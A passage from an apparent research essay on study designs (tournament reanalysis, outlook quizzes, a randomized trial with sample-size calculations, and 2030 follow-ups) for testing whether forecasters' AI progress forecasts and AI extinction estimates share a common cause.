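| Compare each participant's AI progress forecasts and extinction estimate | The two correlate, but less among people with the same nuclear and biological risk estimates | The two correlate, even among people with the same nuclear and biological risk estimates | No correlation |
| Measure people's outlook with questions on other subjects | Outlook predicts both judgments, and people with the same outlook show no correlation between them | The correlation remains among people with the same outlook | No single trait predicts both judgments |
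| Show some forecasters their missed AI forecasts | Extinction estimates stay put, unless the misses weaken the trait itself, in which case nuclear estimates rise too | AI progress forecasts and AI extinction estimates rise, nuclear estimates hardly move | Only AI progress forecasts rise |
| Follow participants until the 2030 questions resolve | People who expected little from AI also expected little change elsewhere | People whom AI surprised most raise their AI extinction estimates most | The size of the surprise doesn't predict the revision |

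### Reanalyzing the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public package of data and code, contains the superforecasters' and experts' individual forecasts under anonymous user IDs. It also includes the experts' specialties, the text of the questions and the tournament stage of each forecast.

An analyst would start with each person's signed AI error, the forecast minus the result. These errors aren't directly comparable because participants answered different questions. Someone who got the Mathematical Olympiad question would look more mistaken than someone who didn't. It is fairer to subtract the question's average forecast from each person's forecast and divide by the spread of the forecasts. This doesn't change how people rank on a question, since the result is the same for everyone. It also lets the analyst include AI questions that haven't resolved, such as the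 date of advanced AI, so each person's score uses more answers.

The analyst would then correlate these scores with the log-odds of AI extinction, separately for superforecasters and AI experts. Otherwise the difference between the groups could produce a correlation by itself.

Forecasts from the first stage are the best to use, because people made them before seeing anyone else's. According to Hadshar, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the AI experts' grew by 35%. Some of the superforecasters' later agreement may have come from teammates influencing each other.

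If the two judgments do correlate, the next step is to compare people who gave similar estimates of nuclear and biological risk. A general disposition should lower those estimates too, so the correlation should shrink under a common cause. The usual formula for the correlation between *C* (the progress forecast) and *R* (the AI extinction estimate) among people with the same *N* (the nuclear estimate) is

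(*r*<sub>CR</sub> − *r*<sub>CN</sub> × *r*<sub>RN</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>CN</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>RN</sub>²)).

In the earlier one-trait model, the trait had a correlation of 0.5 with the progress forecast and 0.4 with the extinction estimate, so those two correlated at 0.20. Suppose the trait also has a correlation of 0.4 with the nuclear estimate. The nuclear estimate then correlates at 0.20 with the progress forecast and 0.16 with the AI extinction estimate, and the formula gives

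(0.20 − 0.20 × 0.16) / √((1 − 0.20²)(1 − 0.16²)) ≈ 0.17.

Because the nuclear estimate is such a weak measure of the trait, controlling for it would barely reduce the correlation even if a common cause produced all of it, and the result would look much like mediation. A large drop would be good evidence of a common cause, but a small drop would be little evidence either way.

Biological risk is a worse control than nuclear risk. Someone who expects very capable AI may also expect it to help people make pathogens, so the biological estimate is partly a consequence of the AI forecast. Comparing only people with the same biological estimate could then hide a real link, or create one that doesn't exist. Suppose progress forecasts and AI extinction estimates are unrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.4 with the biological estimate. The formula then gives

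(0 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ −0.19,

and the analyst would wrongly conclude that people who expect more from AI tend to fear it less. The correlations alone would give no warning of this. Estimates of natural dangers such as asteroids would be a useful extra control, because AI can't make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth. They would mainly pick up people's habits in writing very small numbers.

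The superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction risk by 2100 span about eleven orders of magnitude, and some participants answered exactly zero, which can't be converted to log-odds. If the analyst replaces zero with one in a quadrillion, a few people could determine the result. The analyst can avoid this by ranking the answers, or by repeating the analysis with AI catastrophe, for which the superforecasters' median estimate was higher, at 2.13%.

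Nobody can check whether the tiny estimates are accurate. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 remark by Philip Tetlock and the risk writer Nassim Taleb that no one had worked out how a tournament could test probabilities between 0.00000001% and 1%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is in that range. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is working on ways to improve such forecasts.

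The tournament is also so small that this study, like the published comparisons, could rule out a strong link but not a weak one.

The package lists each expert's specialty, so the same files could also show whether the AI specialists were as cautious about hydrogen as the superforecasters.

But the package lists no file for the closing survey. Publishing its individual answers might be the cheapest way to get better evidence.

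### Measuring outlook with questions on other subjects

Researchers could measure people's outlook with questions unrelated to AI or disasters, instead of inferring it from their fear of nuclear war.

Researchers could test for a normalcy prior by showing participants twenty years of figures for an unnamed technology and asking them to estimate the figure ten years later. The technologies should include some that kept improving quickly, like solar panels, and some that stalled, like the speed of passenger jets. Hiding the names keeps participants from recalling the answers. Someone who guesses too low for the technologies that kept improving but does well on those that stalled expects slow change in general.

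Researchers could test for distrust of long arguments by presenting five-step arguments on unfamiliar subjects, stating a probability for each step, and asking how likely the conclusion is. A person who distrusts such arguments will give an answer well below the product of the five probabilities. Half the arguments should lead to bad outcomes and half to good ones, because a person who gives low answers only for bad outcomes is showing optimism rather than distrust of long arguments.

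If a normalcy prior is the common cause, the technology score should predict both AI progress forecasts and extinction estimates, and the two should be uncorrelated among people with the same technology score. If the technology score predicts only the progress forecasts and the argument score predicts only the extinction estimates, people made the two judgments separately and for different reasons. If progress forecasts themselves influence extinction estimates (mediation), then among people with the same scores, those who expect more from AI should still give higher extinction estimates.

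This test can easily go wrong, because no short quiz measures a person's outlook precisely. In the one-trait model, controlling for a perfect measure would reduce the correlation from 0.20 to zero. Controlling for a quiz with a reliability of 0.6 would leave a correlation of about 0.09, which a researcher could mistake for mediation. The chance that this leftover correlation is statistically significant is about 15% with 100 participants and about 82% with 1,000, so a researcher running the larger study is much more likely to draw the wrong conclusion.

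Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that this kind of error is most common when samples are large and reliability is moderate, and that its rate sometimes approaches 100%. They recommend models that estimate and adjust for measurement error. For this study, that would mean giving each person two or more separate quizzes on the same trait and using the agreement between them to estimate how noisy each quiz is.

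The progress forecasts need the same treatment. If they were measured noisily, outlook would appear to affect extinction estimates directly, even if it affected them only through those forecasts.

### A randomized trial with people's own mistakes

An experiment could avoid many of these problems by changing one belief and seeing whether the other changes too. Researchers would first ask forecasters about AI progress, extinction from AI, and nuclear war. They would then show a randomly chosen half the AI forecasts they had gotten wrong, show the other half the climate forecasts they had gotten wrong, and ask everyone the same questions again.

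The study includes the climate group because seeing any mistake may lower a forecaster's general confidence. A less confident person tends to move extreme probabilities toward the middle, so an extinction estimate could rise from 0.4% to 1% without any change in what the person expects from AI. Giving both groups some information also avoids comparing informed people with uninformed ones, which *Steering clear of experimental economics hazards* warns against.

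Forecasters expected too much progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, though, so reminding the climate group of those misses might strengthen their prior that things will stay normal and lower their estimates. A third group that sees no results would show which of the other two groups' estimates had changed, but the trial would then need more people.

The trial is a good test of mediation, which predicts that AI extinction estimates will rise along with AI progress forecasts. It is poor at distinguishing a stable common cause from separate judgments, because the extinction estimate would not change in either case. To distinguish them, researchers would also need to know whether the two judgments correlate across people. If they do, but changing one doesn't affect the other, a common cause is the more likely explanation.

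The main practical obstacle is the number of participants. Suppose the difference between the groups is 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between people. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the formula in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* gives

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390 people per group.

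Using each person's first answer as a baseline reduces this, because most of the differences between people are already there at the start. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, the number falls to

390 × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 75 per group.

The trial would then need 150 people, or 780 without the baseline. Good Judgment has "nearly 200" professional superforecasters, according to its *Who are the Superforecasters?*, so even the smaller trial would need about three-quarters of them. Only the 80 or so superforecasters who took part in the 2022 tournament could look back at their own wrong forecasts from it. With 40 of them in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.27 standard deviations or larger.

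An effect of 0.2 standard deviations may be too large to expect. Given their range, the superforecasters' extinction estimates probably have a standard deviation of about two powers of ten, so an effect of that size would multiply the typical estimate by 10<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 2.5. By the earlier calculation, superforecasters who raised their chance of AGI from 13% to 60%, and changed nothing else, would multiply their estimate by about 2.8. Under pure mediation, the smaller trial would therefore be large enough only if a reminder of some missed forecasts raised people's chance of AGI by almost that much. If it moved them halfway, to about 37%, the trial would need about 140 people per group, which is more than Good Judgment's entire network.

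A correlation of 0.9 is also optimistic unless people answer twice in one sitting, when they can remember their first number. But asking again within the hour makes it easy to guess what the researchers hope to see, a problem that *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) lists for such studies. Waiting a few weeks would help, but if the correlation then fell to 0.7, the trial would need about 200 people per group.

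Researchers could recruit from Good Judgment's public site, which has more than 100,000 users. That would give them enough participants, but the results might not apply to superforecasters.

The participants also have to learn something new. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, points out that people who already hold correct beliefs are less likely to respond to correct information. By late 2026, every superforecaster knows that AI has done better than people expected in 2022, and many have raised their forecasts. Showing them more recent misses, such as the 2025 forecasts that underestimated AI companies' revenue, would be a stronger treatment. Recording their AI forecasts just before and after they see the misses would show whether the treatment had changed those forecasts. If it hadn't, an unchanged extinction estimate would not be evidence for or against mediation.

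### The nearest experiments so far

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and then took questions. Eighty-nine audience members answered the same survey questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In the second survey, 29 people chose a higher range of probabilities than in the first, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

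| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The event doesn't isolate the effect of beliefs about AI's capabilities, because the survey had no question about how capable people expected AI to become. A person could have raised their estimate because they now expected superhuman AI, or because they already expected it and now thought it would be hostile. There was no control group, so the rise could also reflect pressure to agree with the speaker, a possibility Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

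The survey would be hard to reuse with superforecasters. Its lowest answer option was "under 5%", which covers the tournament medians of both the superforecasters and the AI experts, so a superforecaster's estimate could rise from 0.38% to 4% without changing their answer. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. This rules out one of the skeptics' main reasons for low estimates, which is that they expect governments and the public to respond to danger.

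People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. Superforecasters who spent four months on these arguments in 2022 are probably closer to the experts. If so, a trial seems more likely to affect them with evidence about their own forecasts than with another case for worrying about AI.

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a randomized experiment on AI timelines in March 2024. They told three groups of Americans that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that among the 2,440 participants, shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for policies such as a universal basic income. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry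 about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because people found it more believable.

The dates also barely shifted when people expected jobs to disappear, so the experiment can't show how a larger change in expectations would affect people's fears. It included no questions about extinction. No published study appears to have used a randomized experiment to change people's expectations of AI progress and then measured their estimates of extinction risk.

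### Questions that resolve in 2030

The tournament's next large set of questions covers AI's effects on society as well as its abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute lists labor force participation in rich countries, the share of the American economy from software and information services, and spending on computer research. Other questions cover global temperature, solar and wind electricity, deadly disease outbreaks and the use of nuclear weapons.

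This range of subjects makes it easier to separate a general normalcy prior from doubts about AI. People with a strong normalcy prior should have expected little change in employment and solar power, and few nuclear attacks or major outbreaks. Scaling skeptics should have given unusual forecasts only on the AI questions and perhaps the economic ones. If the people with the lowest extinction estimates forecast AI's abilities much as everyone else did but expected less change in employment, that would support the idea that they doubted society changes quickly, as the 2023 debate suggested.

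Researchers can already check which forecasts are correlated, because people made them in 2022. When the 2030 results are in, researchers will also be able to see whose cautious forecasts were wrong, and on which subjects. The institute could then ask the same people about extinction again and compare how much the results surprised each person with how much that person changed their estimate.

That comparison would be weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The people most surprised by AI may also assume most strongly that the world changes slowly, which could stop them from revising their extinction estimates. The result would then look like separate judgments even if the low forecasts and low risk estimates shared a cause. Some participants may also be hard to find eight years later.

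Much of the surprise has already happened, so a survey in 2030 would combine several years of changes and couldn't show which belief changed first. Annual questions would be better. The institute's LEAP panel already surveys the same people repeatedly, and adding a question about AI extinction would show whether those who raise their forecasts of AI progress raise their extinction estimates in the same survey or a later one.

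Some of the most relevant questions have too few forecasts to compare individuals. About 30 superforecasters gave a probability that Nick Bostrom will say AGI exists by 2030, so a correlation between those probabilities and their extinction estimates would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant. For the five AI experts who answered, it would have to reach 0.88.
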